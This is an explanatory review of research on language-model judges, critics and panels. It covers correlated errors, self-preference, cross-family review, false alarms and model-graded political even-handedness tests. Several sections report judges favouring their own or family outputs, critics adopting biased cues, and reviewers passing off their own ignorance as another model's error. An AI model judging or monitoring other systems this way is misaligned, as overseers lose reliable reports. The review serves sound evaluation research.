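The number of effective votes is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. It depends only on how pairs of judges err together, while the majority's accuracy also depends on how larger groups err together.

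The table shows two invented panels of three judges, each answering four questions. It lists the judges who are wrong.

| Question | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Judges 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | Judges 1 and 2 | Judge 1 |
| 3 | Judges 1 and 3 | Judge 2 |
| 4 | Judges 2 and 3 | Judge 3 |

In both panels, every judge is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on one. The correlations are therefore all zero, and the formula gives each panel three effective votes. But the majority is wrong on three questions in panel A and on only one in panel B. However, all three judges in panel B are wrong on question 1, so no way of choosing among their answers could get that question right.

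Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems, and some of those failures could be grading errors.

Question format also mattered. For every multiple-choice science question, at least one model chose the right answer, probably because with so many models some will guess correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong. Five model judges graded the free-text answers, so any errors the judges share could have affected this figure. Still, a panel that seems to have few shared gaps on multiple-choice tests may have more when it judges open-ended answers.

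### When a panel still helps

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made the earlier case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They combined three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) and found that the panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. The table gives each judge's kappa (agreement beyond chance) with the human graders on three sets of factual questions. The three members' average is calculated from their separate scores.

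| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average member | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Kohli reconciles the two studies by describing this as a comparison with the average judge, but the main comparison was with GPT-4, which did poorly partly because of its instructions. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. Kohli's point about the best judge still holds, because the panel clearly beat its average member but was only slightly ahead of its best member on two datasets and slightly behind on the third.

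Verga and colleagues' judges were also given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the target's answer matched it, so gaps in knowledge that the judges share matter much less. The remaining errors are more likely to come from one judge's quirks, and a panel can reduce errors of that kind.

The same applies to self-preference and family preference. If one of three judges favours a target by 6 points and the others don't, their average favours it by 2. Verga and colleagues compared judges' marks with human marks on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Each model that also served as a judge received its most generous marks, relative to the human ones, from itself. The gap between the panel's marks and the human marks varied less across targets than any single judge's gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

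A panel also works better when its members are about equally accurate. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 2 points less accurate on easier questions and 10 points less accurate on harder ones, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Chen then took six models of similar accuracy and compared groups of three with three answers from the best single model. The groups were 2.7 points more accurate on average, but on mathematics the gain was 2 points and not statistically significant.

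A panel of strong judges may be only slightly more accurate than the best judge alone. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. But finding the best judge requires questions with known answers. Without them, using a panel at least avoids the risk of relying on a single judge that turns out to be bad.

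Known answers, if available, can also improve the panel. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and allowed up to two replacements. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, but they raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points because they made different mistakes from the judges they replaced. The researchers chose and tested the replacements on the same items, so the gain on new items might be smaller.

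Giving the judges reliable information can help far more than changing the panel. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) altered a number or a name in true claims and showed the results to three small judges from different families. All three accepted the same false claim 3.1 times as often as independent errors would predict for altered numbers, and 18.1 times as often for altered names. Their errors were slightly less correlated for names (0.37) than for numbers (0.40), so the larger multiple doesn't mean that they shared more errors about names. A multiple can be large simply because independent judges with low error rates would almost never all be wrong together.

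When Zhou and Lin gave the same judges a trusted reference text for each claim, the judges did not unanimously approve any false claims. That is the best case, because the references were correct and relevant. With references from a simple search tool, the judges still accepted fewer false claims, but they also rejected more true ones.

### When the human labels are uncertain

All these measurements depend on a standard for what counts as an error, and that standard is doubtful for ambiguous items. If 60 of 100 people choose one label and 30 choose another, a judge that picks the second label counts as wrong even though 30 people agree with it. Kohli acknowledges this problem, which affects many of the items because the sample deliberately included equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement. At least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items.

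Ambiguity creates correlated errors even among people who answer independently, because everyone is more likely to miss the majority label on a divisive item. Kohli estimated that ten randomly drawn human labels on MNLI were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.18, and to only 2.67 on the 179 clearer items. Ambiguity therefore explains some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

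Faulty labels can also make accurate judges appear to share errors. Suppose two judges are always right and the answer key is wrong on 10% of items. Each judge will appear to have a 10% error rate, and their errors will have a correlation of 1. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect when they used only five of the 100 human labels per MNLI item as the standard. A related measure of the 32 judges' diversity fell from 4.24 to 3.35, although the judges' answers hadn't changed.

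The same uncertainty affects evidence from newer models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three recent language-model judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with decision models, which give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, across seven datasets with graded scales, the language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

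Building a judge differently therefore didn't make its mistakes very different. But 72 of Jev's confident errors were on items that several people had rated, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those items. On these 62, the models may share a mistake, or they may share a reasonable reading that most raters didn't choose.

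## When a critic from another family finds real faults

Two models from different families often accept the same false claim, but a critic can usually also read how the other model reached its answer. It may notice a step that doesn't follow, even if it couldn't have solved the problem itself. Or it may just answer the question again. Final answers may improve either way, but answering again adds nothing the critic couldn't have supplied without seeing the other model's work.

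### How much a critic improves the answers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. All 37 answered the questions, and in the main comparison 21 also acted as critics. A critic read a question and a proposed solution, reasoned step by step, and marked the solution correct or incorrect. The solution came from the critic itself, another model in its family, or a model in a different family.

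The researchers measure a critic's usefulness by its *verifier gain*. Suppose a model (the solver) keeps answering a question until the critic accepts an answer. With enough attempts, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the critic's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. The gain is the improvement over the solver alone:

$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

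For example, a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right. The critic accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 54 are right, so the precision is 81.8%, a gain of 21.8 points over the solver's 60%. Lu and colleagues checked the measure by letting solvers try up to ten times, and the predicted gains closely followed the actual ones.

Critics helped least when they checked their own answers, a little more when they checked answers from another model in their family, and most when they checked answers from a different family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

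The contrast was sharpest in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which are trained to reason at length. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already checked their own work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If a Qwen3 solution still contains a mistake, Qwen3 has probably checked it once and missed it, and is likely to miss it again. Qwen3 hasn't already checked the solutions of other families, and a strong model can find many of the mistakes in them.

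Part of the pattern follows from the formula, though. Let *a* be the solver's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the critic accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$\text{verifier gain} = \frac{a(1-a)(t-f)}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

The gain is zero if the critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones (*t* = *f*). It also depends on the solver's accuracy, *a*. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, the critic in the example adds 21.8 points to a solver that is right 60% of the time, but only 6.4 points to one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong solver, while its cross-family average includes weaker ones. Its gain on its own answers would therefore look smaller even if it judged every model's answers equally well.

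The share of wrong answers accepted, *f*, doesn't depend on *a* in this way. But a strong model's remaining mistakes are probably harder for any checker to spot, which could raise *f* for self-checks too.

Lu and colleagues also found that critics from other families accepted more wrong answers, and added less, when their own solutions resembled the solver's. Goel and colleagues similarly found that judges give higher scores to models like themselves. Accuracy may again partly explain this, because two strong models often write similar solutions.

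Critics also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, so a critic can find a fault without knowing the solution. But when checking who won a battle, a critic can do little more than answer the question again, which requires knowing who won.

### Accepting one's own mistakes

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of harder mistakes by having every critic check the same ones. Six small open models answered questions about medical images. Each model then checked the wrong answers of all six in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts. The analysis adjusts for how lenient each critic is and how convincing each model's mistakes are, much like the formula for the parts of a score.

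All six critics were still more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A critic that accepted half of other models' comparable mistakes would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

Some of this is ordinary self-preference. In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the critics favoured their own right answers by 5 to 14 points and their own wrong answers by 6 to 36 points. On average, the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong answers, but most of the individual differences were too uncertain to interpret.

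When a model that had made a mistake answered the question again without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. A critic from another family has an advantage because it is less likely to hold the same mistaken belief. But it would have this advantage even if it only answered the question itself, without critiquing the first model's answer.

### Reading the reasoning or answering again

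*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a test of re-answering. Qwen2.5-72B answered multiple-choice exam questions that each came with one of four cues: a claim that 87% of respondents had chosen a certain option, a claim that leading professors favoured a certain option, an irrelevant paragraph, or the user's own opinion that a wrong option was right. A critic from another family then received the same question and cue, along with Qwen's reasoning and answer, and made the final choice. The critic's instructions contained no warning about bias.

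The researchers also had each critic answer the questions alone, with the same cues. Each cell of the table shows the model's accuracy alone, then the final accuracy when it acted as Qwen's critic, both in per cent.

| Model | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant paragraph | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no critic | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 → 88.7 | 78.0 → 82.8 | 93.5 → 94.0 | 59.5 → 64.0 |
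| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5 → 41.5 | 50.5 → 58.5 | 93.5 → 79.0 | 62.5 → 69.0 |
| GLM-5 | 72.5 → 57.5 | 59.0 → 71.5 | 89.5 → 93.0 | 88.5 → 89.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5 → 72.5 | 75.5 → 62.0 | 95.0 → 90.5 | 81.5 → 82.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5 → 40.0 | 82.0 → 50.0 | 97.0 → 80.5 | 88.0 → 71.5 |

GPT-4o was the best critic for the first three cues. It was the worst for the user-opinion cue, where Qwen's answers were slightly more accurate without it. Working alone, Kimi-K2.5 resisted the majority-opinion cue better than any other model, with 87.5% accuracy, but accuracy was only 40.0% when it served as the critic.

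Wang and colleagues conclude that resisting a cue and correcting another model's response to it are different abilities, and that what matters is how well a critic overturns the other model's biased reasoning. But a failure to overturn bad reasoning can't explain Kimi's score of 40%. Qwen was right 83% of the time, so a critic that changed nothing would have scored about 83%. To score 40%, Kimi must have replaced right answers with wrong ones on at least 43% of the questions.

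The instructions may have contributed to this. The published version tells the critic to choose the better response and answer "A or B", but the exam questions come from a collection in which most have ten options. If the researchers used that wording for the exam questions, some critics may have followed it too literally. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi scored 80.5% when the cue was an irrelevant paragraph.

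One test for re-answering is to compare a critic's result with its accuracy when it answers alone. GLM-5 was the best critic for the user's opinion and raised Qwen's accuracy from 65.5% to 89.0%. But GLM-5 scored 88.5% without seeing Qwen's work, so reading the reasoning may have added almost nothing. The totals don't prove this, because GLM-5 might have corrected some of its own mistakes and made about as many new ones. Comparing its two answers to each question would show whether it did.

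A critic that learns something from the reasoning should do better than either model alone. Critics did so in six of the 20 combinations in the table, and the largest improvement was 5.7 points, for GPT-4o on the majority-opinion cue. Each figure comes from 200 questions, and the researchers give no margins of error. If we treat the figures as independent samples, the margin of error for a difference between two of them is roughly 7 to 9 points, so none of the six improvements is clearly more than chance.

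Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the critic according to the cue, using GLM-5 when the cue is the user's opinion and GPT-4o for the other three cues. They chose the critics using half the questions and tested the choice on the other half. Average accuracy there was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o and 80.5% for Qwen alone. This method requires knowing in advance which type of cue each question contains. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 88.6% on the full set of questions without a critic or any knowledge of the cue.

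Similarly, the last model in a chain of six seems to have decided the result almost regardless of what the other five had written. When the researchers passed the majority-opinion questions through the chain, accuracy was 39.0% with Kimi last and 83.5% with Qwen last, close to the 40.0% and 83.0% that Kimi and Qwen reached as lone critics.

The strongest sign that critics used the reasoning comes from a different task, in which models chose the better of two responses after the user had expressed a preference. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human label 31.0% of the time alone and 47.0% as Qwen's critic, although Qwen's own score was only 25.5%. Kimi rose from 42.5% to 52.5%. But random guessing between two options would score 50%, so anything that made the critics follow the user less consistently would move their scores towards 50%, even if they were no better at recognising the better response.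 GPT-4o, the only model clearly above 50% alone, fell from 58.5% to 53.0% when it acted as a critic.

A critic can also check for a specific feature instead of just giving its own answer. Jin and colleagues tried this with a single model in separate conversations. If the model accepted an answer but gave a different one when it answered the question again, it had to name the smallest visible difference between the two. In a new conversation, it then looked for that feature in the image without seeing either answer. The second answer only determined what to look for and didn't count as a vote. This procedure withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted (2,809) and 12.1% of the right ones (1,064).

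### A fresh conversation or a different model

Wang and colleagues didn't test Qwen2.5-72B as a critic of its own reasoning, so we can't tell from their results how much of any improvement came from a second look and how much from using a different model. Song (2026) tries to separate the two effects in *When Does a Second Model Help?*

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It planted five errors in each, 150 in all, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the texts under ten conditions, with 90 reviews per condition. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines recall (the share of planted errors found) with precision (the share of reported faults that matched a planted error). These are the main results, in per cent.

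| Reviewer | What it saw | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Text and original request | 32.3 | 28.6 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | 32.1 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text only | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| Claude, new conversation | Text only | 28.6 | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| Claude, original conversation | Everything so far | 27.1 | 26.2 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text only | 27.0 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
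| Claude, new conversation | Text and original request | 23.8 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| Claude, second review in the original conversation | Everything so far | 21.7 | 21.0 | 22.7 |

Starting a new conversation made little difference. Claude's F1 was 1.5 points higher than in the original conversation when it saw only the text, which wasn't a statistically significant difference, and 3.3 points lower when it also saw the request. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation lowered its F1, and this was the only condition that differed significantly from a new conversation with the text alone.

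This seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues, who found that models were much more likely to approve unsafe code when it appeared in their own earlier reply. When models rated the harmfulness of stories about moral dilemmas, their ratings also shifted most for stories they had written themselves. But those models had to rate their own work, whereas Song told Claude to look for errors. Claude had also planted those errors on request, rather than making them while trying to be right. A model reviewing its own work usually still holds the beliefs that led to its mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage that planted errors largely remove.

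Using a different model didn't significantly improve the score either. GPT-5.4's F1 was 3.5 points higher than Claude's when both were given only the text. But GPT-5.4 did find different errors. Song measured the overlap by dividing the number of errors that both reviews found by the number that at least one of them found.

| Pair of reviews | Overlap in errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude in two new conversations | 52.2% |
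| GPT-5.4 twice | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash twice | 55.1% |
| Claude in a new conversation and in the original one | 59.9% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

Changing the model reduced the overlap modestly, while changing the conversation didn't reduce it. Part of the reduction may have occurred because the models found different numbers of errors.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found more planted errors than two reviews by Claude. In the first round, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of these, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

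But GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer in this round, so most of the 14-point gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two different ones. On the 29 texts where both could be compared, the mixed pair found 56.6% of the errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only 1.3 points.

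The two models also tended to miss the same errors. If they had found errors independently, their findings would have overlapped on about 24 errors instead of 35, and together they would have found about 96.

The best reviewer depended on the material. Given only the text, Claude had an F1 of 40.7% on code, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, Claude had 24.5% and GPT-5.4 had 40.7%. All six conditions with a different model beat all four Claude conditions on tutorials. Song suggests that Claude understands the structure of its own code better, while another model brings different expectations to a document, but didn't test either explanation.

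Several problems make these results tentative. A program matched reported faults to planted errors, and it could count an error as found if the reviewer named the right line but misunderstood the problem. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, although 20 of Claude's 30 first-round reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. The comparison of pairs, however, may overstate Claude's performance, because it uses Claude's best round and Claude found far fewer errors in its later rounds (37 and 29). Song excluded one set of Claude reviews because a script seemed to contain most of its findings, and couldn't verify the others against the model's original output.

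Song also reanalysed an older public set of errors that models had made themselves. A mixed pair found only 0.5 points more of these errors than two reviews by the model that had made them (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). This doesn't refute the main result, because the models and the task were different, but it doesn't support a general advantage for mixed pairs.

### False alarms

Finding more errors is useful only if people can trust the reports. In Song's study, roughly seven in ten reported faults matched no planted error. Some of these were probably real faults, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

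Song attributes 187 of the 1,995 unmatched reports by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of them, the reviewer said a feature or tool didn't exist, apparently because the reviewer hadn't learned about it. This is a clear case of projection, since the reviewer reports its own ignorance as the other model's mistake. Song identified these cases by keywords and didn't check them by hand, so the numbers are approximate.

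The reviewers' severity labels did little to help separate real faults from false alarms. Reviewers from other families rated 55% of their unmatched reports major or critical, while Claude rated 28% of its own that way. A person who read only the complaints rated serious would still see many unfounded ones.

A different model can also raise fewer false alarms. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Either the same model or OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b then reviewed each solution. If the reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini read the critique and tried once more.

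| | Gemini reviews itself | gpt-oss-20b reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% |

Gemini judged its own work more harshly than the other model did, the opposite of self-preference. It caught more of its own mistakes, but it also rejected about a third of its right answers. This did little damage only because Gemini usually didn't act on its critiques. It kept the right answer in 15 of these 18 cases and changed to a wrong one in the other three.

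These numbers also show a weakness of verifier gain. Gemini accepted 41 of its own answers, 34 of them right, so its precision was 82.9% and its gain was 30.9 points. gpt-oss-20b accepted 72 answers, 51 of them right, for a gain of only 18.8 points. By this measure self-review was much better, yet it led to fewer right answers. Verifier gain does not penalize false alarms, on the assumption that the solver can try again until the critic accepts an answer. False alarms matter much more when a rejection leads to only one revision, or when the aim is to learn what is wrong with a model.

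The final accuracies of 58% and 64% weren't significantly different statistically, but the numbers of false alarms were. Technical limits cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. This lowered the number of mistakes the model caught and may have hidden a false alarm or two, but it can't explain a gap of 18 to 1.

A critic can also be too weak to flag errors. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, rejected only two solutions and changed no final answers. In one case, it praised a wrong solution by confidently restating the solution's steps.

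### Where self-criticism does as well

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller advantage in using a different model as the critic. GPT-4o labelled images and short texts and answered questions about medical scans. Six critics, including GPT-4o, then estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, so that people could check the most doubtful ones first. The best critic was usually a different model, but GPT-4o's criticism of its own labels was "highly competitive" on most of the six datasets.

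If the critics were answering the questions again themselves, that would explain much of this. Models that were better at labelling were generally better critics, and the best critic tended to be the second-best labeller. Letting the critic read GPT-4o's reasoning as well as its label didn't help in general, and on four of the six datasets the best method was to have the critic reason for itself from the data and the label alone. For a task like naming the object in a picture, there may be little reasoning to criticise. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each result comes from a single run.

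The evidence from audio is mixed. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,872 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that six models wrote about sound recordings. Two other models labelled each step right or wrong, and people reviewed the labels. When the six models tried to find the wrong steps, two did better on their own reasoning than on other models', and four did worse. The gap was largest for the two strongest of the six, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1.

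The researchers take this as a sign that strong models are blind to their own mistakes. But a strong model's reasoning may contain subtler mistakes that any critic would find harder to catch, as in Lu and colleagues' study. A fairer test would compare how well Step-Audio-R1 and equally capable critics find mistakes in Step-Audio-R1's reasoning. Jin and colleagues made this kind of adjustment and still found that models favoured their own mistakes, so blindness is plausibly part of the explanation here too.

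### What a critic has to beat

The answers a critic accepts should at least be more accurate than the answers it would give by itself. Suppose a weak model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and a strong critic accepts 36 of the 40 right answers and 9 of the 60 wrong ones. The accepted answers are 80% right, up from 40%, so the verifier gain is 40 points. But if the critic would have answered 85% of the questions correctly by itself, it would have been better just to ask the critic.

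The critic should also beat a second review by the original model, done in a new conversation with the same instructions. If it doesn't, the improvement may come from reviewing the work twice. If the new critic is a stronger model, the comparison should also include two reviews by that model, as Song's results show.

Wang and colleagues compared critics with the critics' own answers, but not with a second review by Qwen. Tanveer included a review by the original model but did not report how many of the problems gpt-oss-20b could solve alone, so its 12 repairs might have come from simply knowing the answers.

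These comparisons matter more when the critic's report is supposed to describe the other model than when someone only wants more right answers, since a critic that answers the question well itself is still useful for that. Such a critic can detect a wrong answer without identifying why the other model gave it. To test whether the critic's explanation depends on what the other model wrote, researchers could keep the question and final answer the same and replace the faulty reasoning step with a sound one. If the critic still objects to that step, it isn't describing a fault in the reasoning it was given.

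## Diagnosing political slant, where there is no answer key

Most political questions have no right answer that researchers can check a model's critique against, as they can in mathematics. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate opinion is also a political position. Researchers therefore have to choose a standard before they can say whether a model leans left, and a judge model may apply its own standard for what counts as the middle.

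Developers also have a stake in the result. Anthropic published a test of Claude's neutrality in November 2025, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses equal treatment as the standard. The target receives two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as one to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policies and one to argue for the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 such pairs across 150 US political topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories and jokes.

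Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, reads both replies and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair passes if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. A target model's score is the share of its pairs that pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

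Comparing two replies avoids having to say where the political centre is. But the percentages don't show which side got the worse replies. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy, since the evidence for two opposing positions isn't always equally strong.

The judge's politics can still affect the verdict, because it is instructed to consider how persuasive each argument is. Suppose it finds arguments for higher taxes slightly more convincing than equally good arguments against them. It will fail a pair of equally good essays and pass a pair in which the essay against higher taxes is better. A target with the same leaning might write pairs that seem equally good to both models, and pass every time.

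### What 92% agreement is worth

Anthropic checked its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having two other models grade replies to 250 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 94% of verdicts about even-handedness, and GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar comparison, so Anthropic concluded that the models were substantially more consistent than people.

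These percentages look high partly because most pairs pass. The six targets' scores average 89.5%. If two judges each passed 89.5% of pairs at random, without reading anything, they would both pass 80.1% of them and both fail 1.1%, so they would agree 81.2% of the time. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judges cover:

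$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.812}{1 - 0.812} \approx 0.57$$

This estimate is close to the kappa of 0.55 that Anthropic published for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The kappa for the two Claude models was 0.76. Anthropic calls both values moderate agreement.

Anthropic also points out that most pairs pass, and recommends comparing the models' agreement rate with the human rate instead of relying on kappa. But that comparison is fair only if people passed about as many pairs as the models did, and Anthropic doesn't give the human pass rate. If people also passed 89.5%, their 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.20. If they passed 70%, chance agreement would be 58% and their kappa would be 0.64, higher than that of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. So the models' 92% agreement, compared with 85% for people, doesn't show that the models were more consistent. Even if they were, a bias shared by all the judges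 would also make them agree.

Anthropic also checked how well the targets' overall scores correlated across judges. For even-handedness, the scores given by Sonnet 4.5 correlated above .99 with those given by Opus 4.1 and .86 with those given by GPT-5. But each correlation rests on only six targets, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the .86 runs from about .16 to .98. Llama 4 also scored far below the others, and one outlier can produce a high correlation even if the judges disagree about the order of the rest.

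### Two readings of the same instructions

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic reviewed the disputed pairs by hand and describes the cause in an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Sonnet 4.5 failed. In some of these, one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example because it said only that the issue is complex. In others, both replies were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive.

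Claude's reading seems closer to the judge's written instructions, which are to compare evidence and persuasiveness. But Llama 4's 66% is partly due to the strictness of that reading, and someone who cares only about whether a model helps both sides might prefer GPT-5's.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) found a similar disagreement when it adapted Anthropic's test to 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. It tested three judges on the same 2,419 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash passed 85.9% of them and GPT-5.4-mini passed 97.2%, with a kappa of only 0.28.

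The kappa of 0.28 makes the two judges seem to disagree more than they did, because with pass rates so far apart it couldn't have been higher than about 0.30. The pass rates imply that Gemini failed about 341 pairs and GPT-5.4-mini about 68. For kappa to be 0.28, Gemini must also have failed roughly 64 of those 68. So the judges mostly agreed about the worst pairs but differed in how much imbalance they counted as a failure.

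Most of the disagreement came from 258 pairs in which Gemini rated the target model as more helpful to the supporting side and GPT-5.4-mini found no difference. The researchers examined 12 of these pairs and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some of them, the target had listed the arguments against a policy, as asked, and then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4-mini passed the pairs because both replies contained substantial text. GPT-5 had graded Llama 4 leniently in much the same way, so OpenAI's models may tend to interpret these instructions loosely, although two cases are not much evidence.

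The pass rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, but some other findings don't. Under all three judges, the uneven pairs were concentrated in the same topics (gender, immigration and climate change), and the imbalance usually favoured the supporting side. Refusals showed the same imbalance. The researchers identified these without a judge, by searching for typical phrases and checking each match by hand. Requests to argue against something drew 2.86 times as many refusals as requests to argue for it, though most of the refusals came from three of the 11 models.

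### A developer's model grading its own family

In Anthropic's ranking, a Claude model graded two other Claude models, and a preference for its own model family could have raised their scores. Anthropic also trains Claude to be politically even-handed, so the judge and two of the models it graded may have learned the same idea of balance.

Anthropic replies that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced broadly similar results, but accepts that other judges might give different scores. Opus 4.1 is a weak check because it is also a Claude model. GPT-5 is a better one, and since it and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed most about Llama 4, they must have been closer on the Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 also placed Gemini and Grok above both Claude models, which rules out extreme favouritism. But a bonus of a few points for Claude models could still matter, because Sonnet 4.5 finished only five points ahead of GPT-5.

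The ranking also compares models tested under different conditions, which a different judge wouldn't fix. Anthropic ran the Claude models with their usual system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation), which tells them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic says it used system prompts where they were public, and that these prompts can change the results appreciably.

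Amayuelas and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing each judge's pass rate for its own answers with the average pass rate the other two judges gave those answers. Gemini 3 Flash was 0.45 points harsher on its own answers than the other judges were, although it passed 99.6% of its own pairs in the main test, which could suggest self-preference. GPT-5.4-mini was 0.23 points more generous to its own answers, well within the margin of error.

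Cohere's Command-A, by contrast, rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.4). Some of this gap is general leniency, but Command-A's overall pass rate lay between those of the other two judges, so it was at most 5.7 points above their average. That would leave at least 7 points of extra leniency toward its own answers. Even this estimate may be too high, because Gemini was unusually strict with Command-A's answers, passing 78.0% of them compared with 85.5% of all pairs, which would widen the gap for any lenient judge.

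Command-A also appears to have applied the five-point refusal scale in reverse, since its scores correlated negatively with those of both other judges (−.35 and −.49). Comparing scores with a second judge's is a very good way to expose this kind of error. The researchers chose Gemini for the main test, but they had no human ratings of even-handedness to check it against.

OpenAI relies even more on its own models. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scores replies from 0 to 1 for faults such as presenting political opinions as the tested model's own or covering only one side. All the models tested were OpenAI's, including the judge itself. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models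 scored about 30% lower (less biased) than earlier ones, and estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in actual use show signs of political bias.

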